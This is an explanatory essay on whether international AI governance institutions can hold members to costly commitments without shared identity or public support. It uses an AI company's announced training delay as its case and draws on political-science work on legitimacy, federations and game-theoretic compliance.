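# Whether international AI governance bodies can keep their members' commitment without shared identity or public support

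## What counts as commitment to a joint institution, and what are shared identity and public support?

International AI governance is the attempt by governments, and increasingly by the companies that build AI systems, to manage the technology's risks and benefits together. Much of it runs through joint institutions, which are standing arrangements for states or companies to act together, ranging from a yearly meeting to a federation with its own parliament. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies. The members of such bodies often have little in common, and few citizens follow their work. Holding members to promises that require sacrifice is an old problem in politics, and AI has made it pressing again.

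On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic would extend it if safety work fell short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described his company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and rivals had no obligation to do the same. Four months before the announcement, 1,171 employees of AI companies had said in a joint statement,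 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a joint arrangement of a sort. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed it on 29 September, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and none of its provisions for controls and audits requires a company to hold back a model. It also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

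The commitment therefore has little or no outside enforcement. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might punish a company for breaking a public pledge. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reported that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. If a rival released a much stronger model in January, Anthropic would have to decide for itself whether to keep waiting.

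### Commitment and survival

Commitment means that a member continues to comply, pay and participate when it would gain in the short run by stopping. Compliance shows commitment only when the member has such a reason to stop. Landlocked Switzerland could keep a treaty against aircraft carriers forever, but this would not show how it behaves when tempted to break an agreement.

Before anyone can credit a member with commitment, they need to know that the member is complying and that complying requires a sacrifice. Both are hard to establish for Anthropic's delay. There was no verification, the means by which members check that the others comply. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later training stages anyway, in which case the pause would be a natural gap in the cycle.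 *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint at more length, noting that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Securities law gave outsiders a better reason to believe the company than the accord did. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic had moved something because the prospectus for the company's share offering, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

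It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Amodei presented the delay as a real concession, and lost weeks in a close race surely matter. Yet Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. The newsletter cautioned against reading too much into the rise, since index funds had to buy the stock that day. The delay may well be a real sacrifice, but no outsider could show that at the time.

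Another reader, Jacob Young, replied to Archimedes that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside would blow the whistle. Being exposed this way is an example of an exit cost, which is what a member loses, at home or abroad, by leaving or breaking an agreement. Courts and trading partners can impose exit costs, and so can a member's own staff.

Commitment is also different from an organisation's survival, though people often confuse the two because survival is easier to count. The League of Nations existed in law until April 1946, more than six years after the start of the war it was meant to prevent, but its members had stopped treating its central promise as binding long before they closed its offices. An organisation can also meet every year and publish its minutes without making progress on its mandate. The European Coal and Steel Community ended in 2002 because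 its fifty-year treaty expired, but its members had already moved its work into the European Union, where they continued to cooperate. Statistics on how long organisations last are therefore only indirect evidence of commitment.

### What members sign

States usually make their more serious promises by treaty, a written agreement that binds them under international law. A state that signs a treaty is seldom bound by it until it also ratifies it, confirming that it accepts the obligation, commonly after a vote in its legislature. Ratification can come long after signing, or never. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate voted it down three years later. A government can therefore win praise for signing a treaty even if its legislature later rejects it.

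Many treaties also create a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records and collects dues. It works for the members and can rarely give them orders. Most major treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out how a member may leave and how much notice it must give. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Such a clause makes leaving lawful, but a state that leaves may still face consequences from the other members. Some cautious states are probably more willing to join because they know they can leave.

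Many joint institutions lack some or all of this. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, from small treaty secretariats, such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and from informal coalitions of states, such as the G7 and G20. It also notes a trend in US policy away from treaties and towards nonbinding agreements. The White House accord is an extreme case, because no legislature ratified it and it isn't legally binding, so a company needs no withdrawal clause to leave.

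### Depth, from forum to federation

Legal form is a poor guide to how much an institution demands, because an informal club may demand more of its members than a formal treaty, which may require almost nothing. A more useful measure is depth, which is how far an institution requires members to act differently from how they would act alone.

The literature on AI institutions mostly sorts them by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for example, describes four models, including a scientific commission, a body that sets standards and may monitor compliance, and a joint research project. It gives precedents for each. Sorting such precedents by depth of commitment instead, and adding a level at each end, produces a rough scale.

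| Rung | Example | What a member owes |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | G7 | Attendance, and some effort to agree on a statement |
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Attendance, experts' time and a little money |
| Standard-setter | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Dues, and national rules that match common standards |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Access for inspectors to sites and records, and restraint in what goes on there |
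| Jointly owned laboratory | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | Large yearly payments for decades, and shared control over how to spend them |
| Federation with taxing power | United States | Obedience to federal law, including federal taxes on its own citizens |

The first two rungs are thin bodies, meaning joint institutions that require only talk, reports or small payments. *International AI Institutions* quotes the IPCC's motto, which is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A government can accept an IPCC report in full without changing anything it does. ICAO goes further because its standards are supposed to alter national rules, though a state that cannot or will not follow one may notify the organisation of the difference and continue as before. IAEA members give up a power that governments guard closely, that of keeping outsiders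 away from sensitive sites. A separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, contains the promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the agency's inspectors check that states are keeping it.

The order of the fourth and fifth rungs is debatable. CERN costs its members a lot of money but does not restrict what they do in their own laboratories, whereas nuclear inspection costs most states little but is intrusive for all of them. Money, access and restraint are different kinds of sacrifice, and a government may find one easy and another intolerable. The ladder is good enough to distinguish a forum from an inspectorate, but it is a weak basis for comparing neighbouring rungs.

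The top rung differs from the others because a federal government that taxes citizens directly does not need its member states to keep agreeing to fund it. Before its present constitution, the United States had a Congress that could request money from the states but could not tax. The states often paid late or short, and Congress needed a new commitment from each of them every time it requested money. A federal government with the power to tax needs its member states to obey its laws and not try to leave. That is a much larger promise, but they do not have to renew it every year.

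Bodies that require more commitment face different difficulties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists politicisation and scientific uncertainty as the main challenges for a scientific commission on AI. For a body that sets standards and monitors compliance, the first challenge it lists is getting states to take part at all. The paper also warns that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", even though the great powers might share an interest in safety. The White House accord requires relatively little commitment. Its signatories will meet regularly to work out standards, and each will have an outside evaluator, but no member inspects another. A body that could require and check a delay like Anthropic's would need the same access and restraint as an inspectorate.

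### Shared identity and public support

Many people would say that members accept sacrifices that large only when something beyond the agreement itself ties them together. The two main candidates are shared identity and public support.

Shared identity is a sense among members' populations or leaders of belonging to one group, strong enough that they accept sacrifices for one another. Public support is citizens' approval of an institution. Either can exist without the other. Americans have a strong national identity, but most have told pollsters for years that they disapprove of Congress. Majorities in Sweden and South Korea view the United Nations favourably, but hardly anyone thinks Swedes and South Koreans feel like one people or would pay each other's pensions.

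These terms are hard to apply to companies, which have employees and shareholders rather than populations as states do. The nearest thing to a shared identity among AI developers might be a professional one. A statement signed by 1,171 employees of rival companies is weak evidence of it, but signing is a small sacrifice, and the definition requires a larger one.

Public support needs to be divided further. The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific from diffuse support in the 1960s and defended the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). People give specific support because they like what the authorities have done for them lately. Diffuse support survives bad results. A voter whose party has just lost an election may loathe the new government's every decision and still pay taxes and obey the law, because the voter accepts that the winners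 have the right to govern. The lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes* summarise Easton's scheme and split diffuse support into legitimacy and trust. Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide, whether or not one likes the decision. Trust is a general expectation that things will turn out acceptably without constant watching. Diffuse support is usually compared to a reservoir that fills slowly in good times and that an institution can draw on in bad ones.

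Diffuse support can also decline. Writing just after Watergate, Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, which he thought could be traumatic for a political system. He also cited evidence from E. N. Muller that people's judgements of performance go together with their belief in a regime's legitimacy. If so, specific support may turn into diffuse support over time, which would make the distinction between them less sharp.

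That makes the distinction hard to measure. Easton quoted Davidson and Parker's objection that it depends on people's motives for supporting an institution, which are difficult to detect. He also noted that under Muller's definitions, a well-known measure of diffuse support for the US Supreme Court would actually measure specific support. A survey in which 60% of people approve of an institution does not show how many would still approve after it had decided against them. The clearest test is an unpopular decision, which a young institution may not have made yet. Easton also held that specific support requires people to be aware of what the authorities do, so a body that most citizens have never heard of can hardly earn it.

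Shared identity and public support also partly overlap. Easton held that people can direct support at the authorities of the day, at the regime (its rules and offices) or at the political community as a whole, and attachment to the political community is close to shared identity. The two can be distinguished by asking why people would accept a loss. People who would accept it for the sake of the other members show shared identity, while those who would accept it because the body has the right to decide show diffuse support.

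### The claim in two forms

The strong form of the claim to be tested is that every joint institution needs shared identity or public support to keep its members committed. The weak form is that only deep institutions do, and that shallower ones can rely on something else, such as mutual advantage or fear of retaliation.

A single institution, even one of modest depth, would refute the strong form if its members kept a burdensome promise for years without shared identity or public support. Only a deep institution whose members did the same would refute the weak form. A thin body that has merely lasted refutes neither, because its members may never have had a reason to break their commitments. Collapses alone don't settle much either, because under both forms identity or support is necessary but need not be enough. A union that broke up despite a strong sense of common nationhood, as the United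 Arab Republic did in 1961, is compatible with both.

Evidence of shared identity or public support has to come from something other than the institution's survival, such as surveys or what members gave up for one another outside the institution. Otherwise, the claim that joint institutions need one or the other to keep their members' commitment can't be disproved. A defender can always find some identity that the members of a lasting institution shared, such as being European, being physicists, or fearing the same thing.

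## Why might a joint institution need shared identity or public support?

The usual case for shared identity or public support draws on several writers, most of whom were trying to explain something else, such as how wars end or why minorities should obey majorities. Put together, their claims make an argument with four premises:

1. Joint institutions produce losers, at least some of the time.
2. Losers comply only if they accept the group's right to decide or expect a turn at winning.
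3. That acceptance comes from shared identity or from public support.
4. Without it, leaders gain by defecting, which means breaking the agreement or leaving.

The argument's first premise doesn't hold for a body that never makes anyone lose. The argument therefore supports the weak claim, that deep institutions need shared identity or public support, much better than the strong claim, which covers thin bodies too.

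### How cooperation produces losers

Members join an institution because they expect to gain from it, so it isn't obvious that any of them would lose. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave an example in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) of three countries that share a problem none can solve alone. The possible policies are points on a line, with no agreement at 0. Voters in countries A, B and C most prefer policies at 1, 3 and 5 respectively. A country's loss is the distance between the policy it gets and the one its voters most prefer.

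| Outcome | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| A's preferred policy (1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B's preferred policy (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C's preferred policy (5) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

B's policy is best for the three countries combined, but it leaves A worse off than having no agreement. If every country has a veto, A will block it. Scharpf's solution is for B and C to pay A one unit each. A then loses 0, B loses 1 and C loses 3, and all three do better than they would without an agreement. If B and C could outvote A and paid it nothing, A would have been better off staying out.

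Compensation is hard to arrange even when the total gains exceed the losses. The countries must agree on a rule for dividing the gains, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs. Scharpf thought that good outcomes depended largely on trust, or at least understanding, among the negotiators. The payments also have to continue, because A ends up worse off if B stops paying after A has rewritten its laws.

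A deep institution would refute the first premise if every member, after compensation, did better each year than it would have done alone. An institution that benefits everyone over twenty years but hurts some members in the third year would not refute it, because commitment matters most when members are losing.

### Why a loser would comply

Scharpf considers a decision legitimate when there are good arguments that people have a moral duty to obey it even if it goes against their own preferences. He divides these arguments into two kinds, borrowing from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input-oriented legitimacy comes from participation, based on the idea that people should obey laws that express their own choices. Output-oriented legitimacy comes from the government's ability to solve problems that people can't solve separately, and to solve them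 in the common interest.

Legitimacy from results differs from Easton's specific support because it is supposed to give even people hurt by a particular decision a reason to obey, namely that the system serves the common interest. Scharpf later described legitimacy as relational rather than a fixed characteristic of a policy or political system. On that view, a body might have enough legitimacy to ask for a report but not for a factory closure.

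Both kinds of legitimacy assume that people already agree on who belongs to the group. A minority can trust majority rule only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, and nobody can identify the common interest without knowing whose interests count. Scharpf concluded that democratic legitimacy logically requires a "we identity". He quoted the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who imagined Germany absorbing Denmark and telling the Danes not to worry because they would have full representation in the German parliament. Weiler thought the Danes would be inconsolable because they would accept majority rule only among Danes.

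The German Greens, who Weiler conceded might also be a permanent minority, entered the federal government in 1998, two years after his article. A party can win over voters or find coalition partners, and the hope of doing so gives it a reason to accept defeat. The Danes in Weiler's example could never outnumber the Germans, but they could sometimes be on the winning side when Germans disagreed among themselves. They would be permanent losers only if most important votes divided people by nationality. Similarly, country A loses in Scharpf's example because its position is at one end of the line, but it might be in the middle on another issue. The second premise therefore allows institutions to do without shared identity if the same members don't always lose and no single loss is too large to wait out.

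An institution can also avoid the problem by never overruling anyone. Scharpf cited the Roman-law maxim that people who have consented to something cannot complain that it injured them, and he noted that the European Union's governments adopted most of their decisions by broad consensus. But in his example, a rule of unanimity without side payments leads to A's policy, with total losses of 6 instead of 4, and in harder cases it leads to no agreement. Consent also may not outlast the government that gave it, since its successor may regret the agreement.

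The word "only" in the second premise is the most doubtful part. A member that loses might also comply because it fears retaliation or because leaving would be even worse for it. Evidence against this premise would be a member that loses repeatedly, denies that the institution has any right to decide, sees no prospect of winning later, and still complies.

### Where acceptance comes from

The best-known source for the third premise is *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*, a 1957 study by Karl Deutsch and colleagues. They wanted to know how some groups of people had stopped expecting to fight one another. They used the term "security community" for a group whose members have a real assurance that they will settle disputes without physical fighting. According to Adler and Barnett, in *Security Communities*, the study describes two types. In an amalgamated security community, formerly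 independent units merge under a common government, as the American states did. In a pluralistic one, governments stay independent but their people confidently expect peace with one another.

Deutsch thought that both types depend on a sense of community, which he described partly as a "we feeling". It includes sympathy, trust, some identification with the other members, and an ability to predict what they will do. People acquire it through dealings such as trade, migration, tourism and study abroad. To detect it, Deutsch and his colleagues counted these transactions and checked whether the ones between societies were growing relative to the ones within them.

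A common government isn't enough to create a sense of community. Harvey (2011), in *Amalgamated Security Communities*, explains that Deutsch distinguished amalgamation, the formal merger, from integration, which requires a sense of community as well as strong institutions. The Habsburg Empire was amalgamated but not integrated. Deutsch's conditions for a successful merger included compatible values and a common sense of "us", but also expectations of economic gain, growing administrative capability, and movement of people between regions. Another condition was that groups should change roles fairly often, which is close to the idea that losers need a turn at winning.

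Deutsch's work is only indirect evidence about commitment, because he was explaining peace. Canada and the United States have long been confident that they won't go to war, yet they have disputed the softwood lumber trade since the early 1980s. Not invading a neighbour demands much less of a country than keeping a promise that hurts its own industry. Deutsch's results do suggest that the need for shared identity and institutions depends on how deeply countries integrate. He and his colleagues came to regard pluralistic communities, whose members remain separate states, as the more promising way to eliminate war over large areas, so peace, at least, did not require the identity and institutions that a merger did.

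Adler and Barnett admired Deutsch but thought that by counting transactions he missed the relationships those transactions created. They also thought he paid too little attention to political leaders, business elites and international organisations. They quote a more hostile critic, Stephen Walt, who called shared identity a "weak reed" on which to rest a forecast because loyalties can change quickly. Walt added that quarrels within families are often especially bitter.

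Institutions may produce shared identity, rather than the other way round. Harvey argues that when states combine their armed forces, the decision to become "brothers-in-arms" creates a common identity. If he is right, an institution could start without shared identity and acquire it later, but something else would have to hold its members together until then. His evidence is less useful for institutions without armies, because he defines an amalgamated security community as one whose members have already merged part of their militaries. This gives him few chances to observe a common identity growing out of anything else.

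The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1965), in *Political Unification*, treated identity as one resource among several. He compared the West Indies Federation, the United Arab Republic, the Nordic countries and the European Economic Community. An earlier article, *A Paradigm for the Study of Political Unification*, had set out questions for such comparisons but no answers. Etzioni distinguished coercive power, utilitarian power (the use of money and other material benefits) and "identitive" power, which works through shared values and symbols. His scheme fits the third premise poorly if the premise means that identity alone must hold a union together, because a union with little identitive power might compensate with money, at least while it had enough.

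The third premise would be doubtful if members accepted an institution's right to make decisions that went against them, even though surveys found neither a sense of shared identity nor public support. They might do so because they respect the institution's expertise or the legal procedure it follows.

### Technical tasks and public attention

Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik, two political scientists who have written about the European Union, believe such acceptance is common. Majone distinguished regulation that aims to make everyone better off, such as product-safety rules, from policies that take from some people to give to others. He thought independent experts could legitimately handle the first kind if they were competent and followed fair procedures, but that elected majorities should keep control of redistribution. Moravcsik pointed out that the matters voters care about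 most, including taxes, pensions, schools and health care, remain largely national. Much of the Union's work is of a kind that national democracies also delegate to judges, central bankers and officials. People put up with their central bank's decisions even though few feel any loyalty to it.

Scharpf, who was more worried about European legitimacy than either of them, gave an example that supports their view. In 1998 he observed that the European Court of Justice had expanded its authority with much less attention from governments and parliaments than the creation of the European Central Bank received. By then, European competition law had opened telecommunications, air transport and energy supply to competition, which must have hurt some established firms and their workers. Yet he judged that the legitimacy of the Court's lawmaking had not been seriously undermined. People may have accepted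 the Court's lawmaking, or most may not have noticed it. If they hadn't noticed, the Court's record up to then is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ruling they cared about.

The main reply to Majone and Moravcsik is that an obscure task can quickly become the subject of street protests. Monetary policy was among the most technical European tasks until the euro crisis, when the terms of rescue loans affected wages and pensions. Scharpf's *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* treated that crisis as a failure of output legitimacy. The reply isn't decisive, since no country left the euro, but the crisis shows that a task can join Moravcsik's list of things voters care about without anyone planning it. The same could happen to the work of an AI standards body. Few voters would follow its work on testing methods until it kept a popular product off the market.

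### What leaders gain by defecting

The fourth premise concerns leaders rather than populations. Thomas Franck, a law professor at New York University, edited *Why Federations Fail* (1968), a study of failed unions in East Africa, Central Africa, the West Indies and Malaysia. Birmingham (1968), in *Book Review. Why Federations Fail*, quotes Franck's view that a handful of politicians in East Africa had confused the national interest with their own ambitions. A president who takes his country into a federation may become a provincial governor, which few presidents want.

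Defecting can also benefit a leader who isn't especially ambitious. Scharpf noted that governments negotiate best when they aren't under constant public scrutiny, so afterwards they can't fully explain to voters why they accepted the terms. The opposition can then say that incompetent or disloyal negotiators accepted worse terms than they could have got. A politician who promises to withdraw from the deal has an easy campaign, unless voters feel some loyalty to the institution or to its other members.

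Franck ranked the motives for union in three levels:

- **Primary:** an overriding political or ideological commitment to union as an end in itself. He considered this a prerequisite for success.
- **Secondary:** a common language, the prospect of economic gain and similar advantages. These are important but can't sustain a union alone.
- **Tertiary:** considerations such as ethnic balance or the hope of earlier independence from a colonial power. These can help start a union, but they are likely to pull it apart unless more durable motives join or replace them.

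The third level makes sense because some motives for joining a federation don't last. A colony that joins to gain independence sooner loses that reason to stay once it is independent.

Birmingham had several objections to this scheme. He remarked that the primary requirement was "perhaps" a tautology. It is one if the only evidence of commitment to union is that the union lasted. To test the requirement, someone would have to record beforehand which offices and revenues leaders were willing to give up.

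Birmingham also thought that Franck had dismissed economic motives too quickly. Franck argued that economic gain could not hold a union together, because the Central African Federation had brought impressive gains and failed anyway. Birmingham answered that each member cares whether it is better off itself, not whether the union is. In Scharpf's example, too, the group can gain while a member loses, since moving from no agreement to B's policy cuts the total loss from 9 to 4 but doubles A's loss. In East Africa, Kenya had profited from economic ties at its neighbours' expense, and Tanzania had probably suffered a net loss.

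The figures for Central Africa support the same conclusion. In the three years before the federation, the money economy of Nyasaland, now Malawi, grew by 58%, compared with 37% in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Within the federation, from 1954 to 1957, Nyasaland's growth fell to 35% while Southern Rhodesia's rose to 47%. Most federal revenue came from taxing copper in Northern Rhodesia, but the federation spent most of it in Southern Rhodesia. Nyasaland had more than a third of the population and received very little. Growth rates over three years can change for many reasons, but a government in Nyasaland would have struggled to make an economic case for staying.

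Birmingham believed that racial conflict would have destroyed the Central African Federation even if the gains had been shared evenly. Fewer than 200,000 Europeans controlled it, and more than six million Africans had almost no representation. The Africans were losers who could not expect to win later, as the second premise requires. In the West Indies, he thought the likely economic benefit was too small to overcome a desire for political independence. Budgets don't record that desire, and it is hard to distinguish from the lack of commitment to union that Franck had in mind. Birmingham's account is easier to test than Franck's where tax and spending records exist, but to explain the West Indies he needed a motive much like the one he had criticised.

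Finally, Birmingham objected that blaming the leaders assumes union would have been good for their populations. He pointed to Nigeria, by then in civil war, as a warning about integration that goes too far. A leader who refuses a bad bargain may be doing the job properly. In such cases, leaders defect because their countries are losing, and stronger public attachment to the union would only persuade people to bear the loss for longer.

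It would count against the fourth premise if leaders kept to an unpopular agreement when breaking it would have won them votes, or if they lost office for breaking one that few people cared about. A union that broke up even though every member was clearly gaining would favour Franck over Birmingham. So would a union in which some members kept losing without compensation but stayed. In both cases, threats and what members would lose by leaving would have to be ruled out as explanations.

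## Can interest, threat and enforcement hold members without them?

Joint institutions can manage without shared identity or public support if members that lose out often comply simply because breaking the agreement would leave them worse off. Scholars of international organisations have often explained compliance by what members expect to gain from one another in future. Some scholars of federations have explained it by a common enemy instead.

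### Why egoists might cooperate

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, asked whether the rich market economies could keep cooperating once the United States no longer dominated them. He assumed for the sake of argument that governments care only about their own interests. He started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Selfish players have no reason to cooperate if they meet only once, but they may have one if they expect to keep meeting, because the other side can respond to a breach by refusing to cooperate later.

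Keohane thought that institutions make this reasoning work better. A government may refuse a good deal for fear of a bad one, like someone buying a used car from a seller who knows far more about its faults. Secretariats, regular meetings and agreed standards make it easier to see who keeps promises, and so give each member a reputation to protect. Institutions also link issues. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, a discriminatory tariff became a violation that could affect many other negotiations, rather than a single quarrel between two countries.

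He concluded that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. A government may obey rules it dislikes because the institution would be hard to replace if it broke down. The record he cited was mixed. The United States abandoned the postwar monetary rules in 1971, and governments increasingly protected their industries through "voluntary" limits on exports, which got around GATT without openly breaking it. But the volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83.

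Most of these countries were allied democracies, and many belonged to the North Atlantic area where Deutsch had found a sense of community, so they weren't a good test of whether interest alone is enough. Keohane showed that self-interest alone could explain how these governments behaved, but not that it was their only motive. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai made a different criticism, that scholars in this tradition had made little effort to specify how institutions supply information about compliance.

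### When compliance pays

Keohane made his argument mostly in words, but some algebra shows what it requires. Suppose a member receives R in each period when all members comply. If it breaches the agreement, it receives a larger amount, T, once. The others then stop cooperating with it, and it receives P, which is less than R, in every later period. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the member puts on the next period compared with the present one. If d is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth 90% of the same benefit now.

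- Complying forever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which equals R/(1 − d).
- Breaching is worth T + dP + d²P + …, which equals T + dP/(1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good if R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus the amount the member loses in each later period. The table shows how the threshold changes with R set at 3 and P at 1.

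| Situation | What changes | Lowest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| Modest agreement | T is 5 | 0.50 |
| Deeper agreement | T is 9 | 0.75 |
| Deeper agreement with a one-time exit cost of 2 | T falls from 9 to 7 | 0.67 |
| Modest agreement, slow detection | The member receives 5 for two periods before the others react | 0.71 |
| Modest agreement, lasting lead after a breach | The member receives 4, not 1, in every later period | None |

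In the slow-detection case, the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.71. Institutions that speed up detection can therefore keep a less patient member in the agreement, even if they punish nobody themselves. This is the benefit of information that Keohane had in mind.

A member's d can also depend on how likely its leader is to stay in office. A leader who gives next year a weight of 0.9 but has only a 70% chance of still being in office might act as if d were 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7). That leader would keep the modest agreement if the other members could detect a breach at once, but would break it if detection took two periods.

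Deeper agreements aren't always harder to keep, because they may also bring larger benefits. If R rose from 3 to 5 while T rose from 5 to 9, the threshold would stay at 0.5. Depth becomes a problem when temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, found this pattern in a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. They assumed that both countries were very patient, with a d of 0.95. A treaty that cut tariffs by 5% needed only two periods of punishment to hold, but even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

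The formula assumes that the other members never resume cooperation after a breach. If they withdraw it for only one period, a member of the modest agreement gains 2 from a breach and loses 2 a period later, so it should breach if it is even slightly impatient. Two periods of punishment deter a breach only if d is at least 0.62. Punishing also hurts the other members, because they give up the benefits of cooperating with the offender, and they may well prefer to overlook the breach.

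The last row of the table is the most troubling. A member there receives 4 in every period after a breach, compared with 3 under the agreement, so the more it cares about the future, the more attractive the breach becomes. An AI developer that expected a few months' head start to become permanent would be in this position. Only a large penalty for leaving, a much better deal inside the agreement or some way of taking the lead away again could keep it in.

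### Public support as an exit cost

Public support can affect this calculation even without legitimacy. If voters would punish a leader for breaking an agreement, the breach is worth less to that leader. Dai has studied how such domestic enforcement can work when a treaty has no formal enforcement provisions. For example, a leader with a d of 0.7 would defect from the deeper agreement without public support, because the threshold is 0.75. If defecting brings a one-time loss of votes worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.67 and the leader would comply.

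A fine worth 2 would have the same effect as the lost votes. So would a reward of 1 in every period, which would lower the threshold to about 0.63, although someone would have to keep providing it. Van Aaken and Simsek (2021), in *Rewarding in International Law*, argue that scholars have concentrated on penalties and neglected rewards. In this model, public support is one way to keep members committed, and an institution with good verification or generous benefits may not need it. Public opinion can also make leaving more tempting if voters dislike the agreement.

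Shared identity changes the payoffs in a similar way. Keohane gave two examples of prisoners who would refuse to betray each other. A Mafia member stays silent because he would be killed for confessing, and a strongly ethical prisoner does so because she would be tormented by guilt. Members of a joint institution who care about one another resemble the ethical prisoner, but an observer can't tell from compliance alone which motive a member has.

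### What a good record of compliance proves

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom behave like players calculating thresholds. Reassessing whether every treaty is still worthwhile would take more time and staff than governments can spare. Officials follow an established rule by default, and anyone who proposes openly breaking it has to make a strong case. When states fall short, it is often for reasons such as an ambiguous text or a lack of administrative capacity, rather than because they decided to cheat. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, so Chayes and Chayes thought scholars should pay more attention to other ways of improving compliance.

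Downs and colleagues replied to this school of thought that a high rate of compliance may only show that the agreements require little. In their analogy, a school-board member hears orchestras from two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. Both make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises that they expect to break.

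They use "depth" to mean how much a treaty requires of its members, and they found that several celebrated agreements were shallow. SALT II, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear arms, would have let the number of weapons rise by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it.

When agreements did demand more, governments often cheated or strengthened enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set a 33,000-ton limit for aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. The United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994. When governments replaced GATT's arrangements with those of the World Trade Organization, which covered more of their trade policy, they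 also made it much harder for a losing country to block a ruling.

Chayes and Chayes had anticipated part of this criticism. They said no one could measure the general level of compliance, and asked how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They had no statistics to prove that states tend to comply, but assumed it because the assumption was useful for improving treaties. They agreed that states sign treaties that suit their interests, but added that negotiating can change what governments think their interests are.

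That point makes depth harder to measure. If talks about the ozone layer helped persuade governments to cut emissions, cuts made before ratification may be a result of cooperation rather than evidence that the treaty required nothing. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War were a difficult case for Downs and colleagues, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. This may be right, but their argument depends heavily on guesses about what states would otherwise have done.

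Oil pollution from tankers is better evidence for enforcement, because the rules changed and compliance can be compared before and after. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive to install and reduced cargo space. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check for the equipment, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

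The tanker case comes close to refuting the claim that every joint institution needs shared identity or public support. Owners surely did not fit the tanks out of goodwill toward foreign shipping companies. But they bore most of the cost, so the case is weaker evidence about whether governments would accept such losses themselves. Oil spills were also unpopular, which may have encouraged governments to enforce the rules.

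Enforcement only works if someone is willing to carry it out. Downs and colleagues thought leaders deliberately kept trade penalties modest because they expected to need to protect an industry themselves one day. They also conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Penalties can keep a member from leaving, but getting it to join may require a change in its interests.

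### Common enemies and unpaid bills

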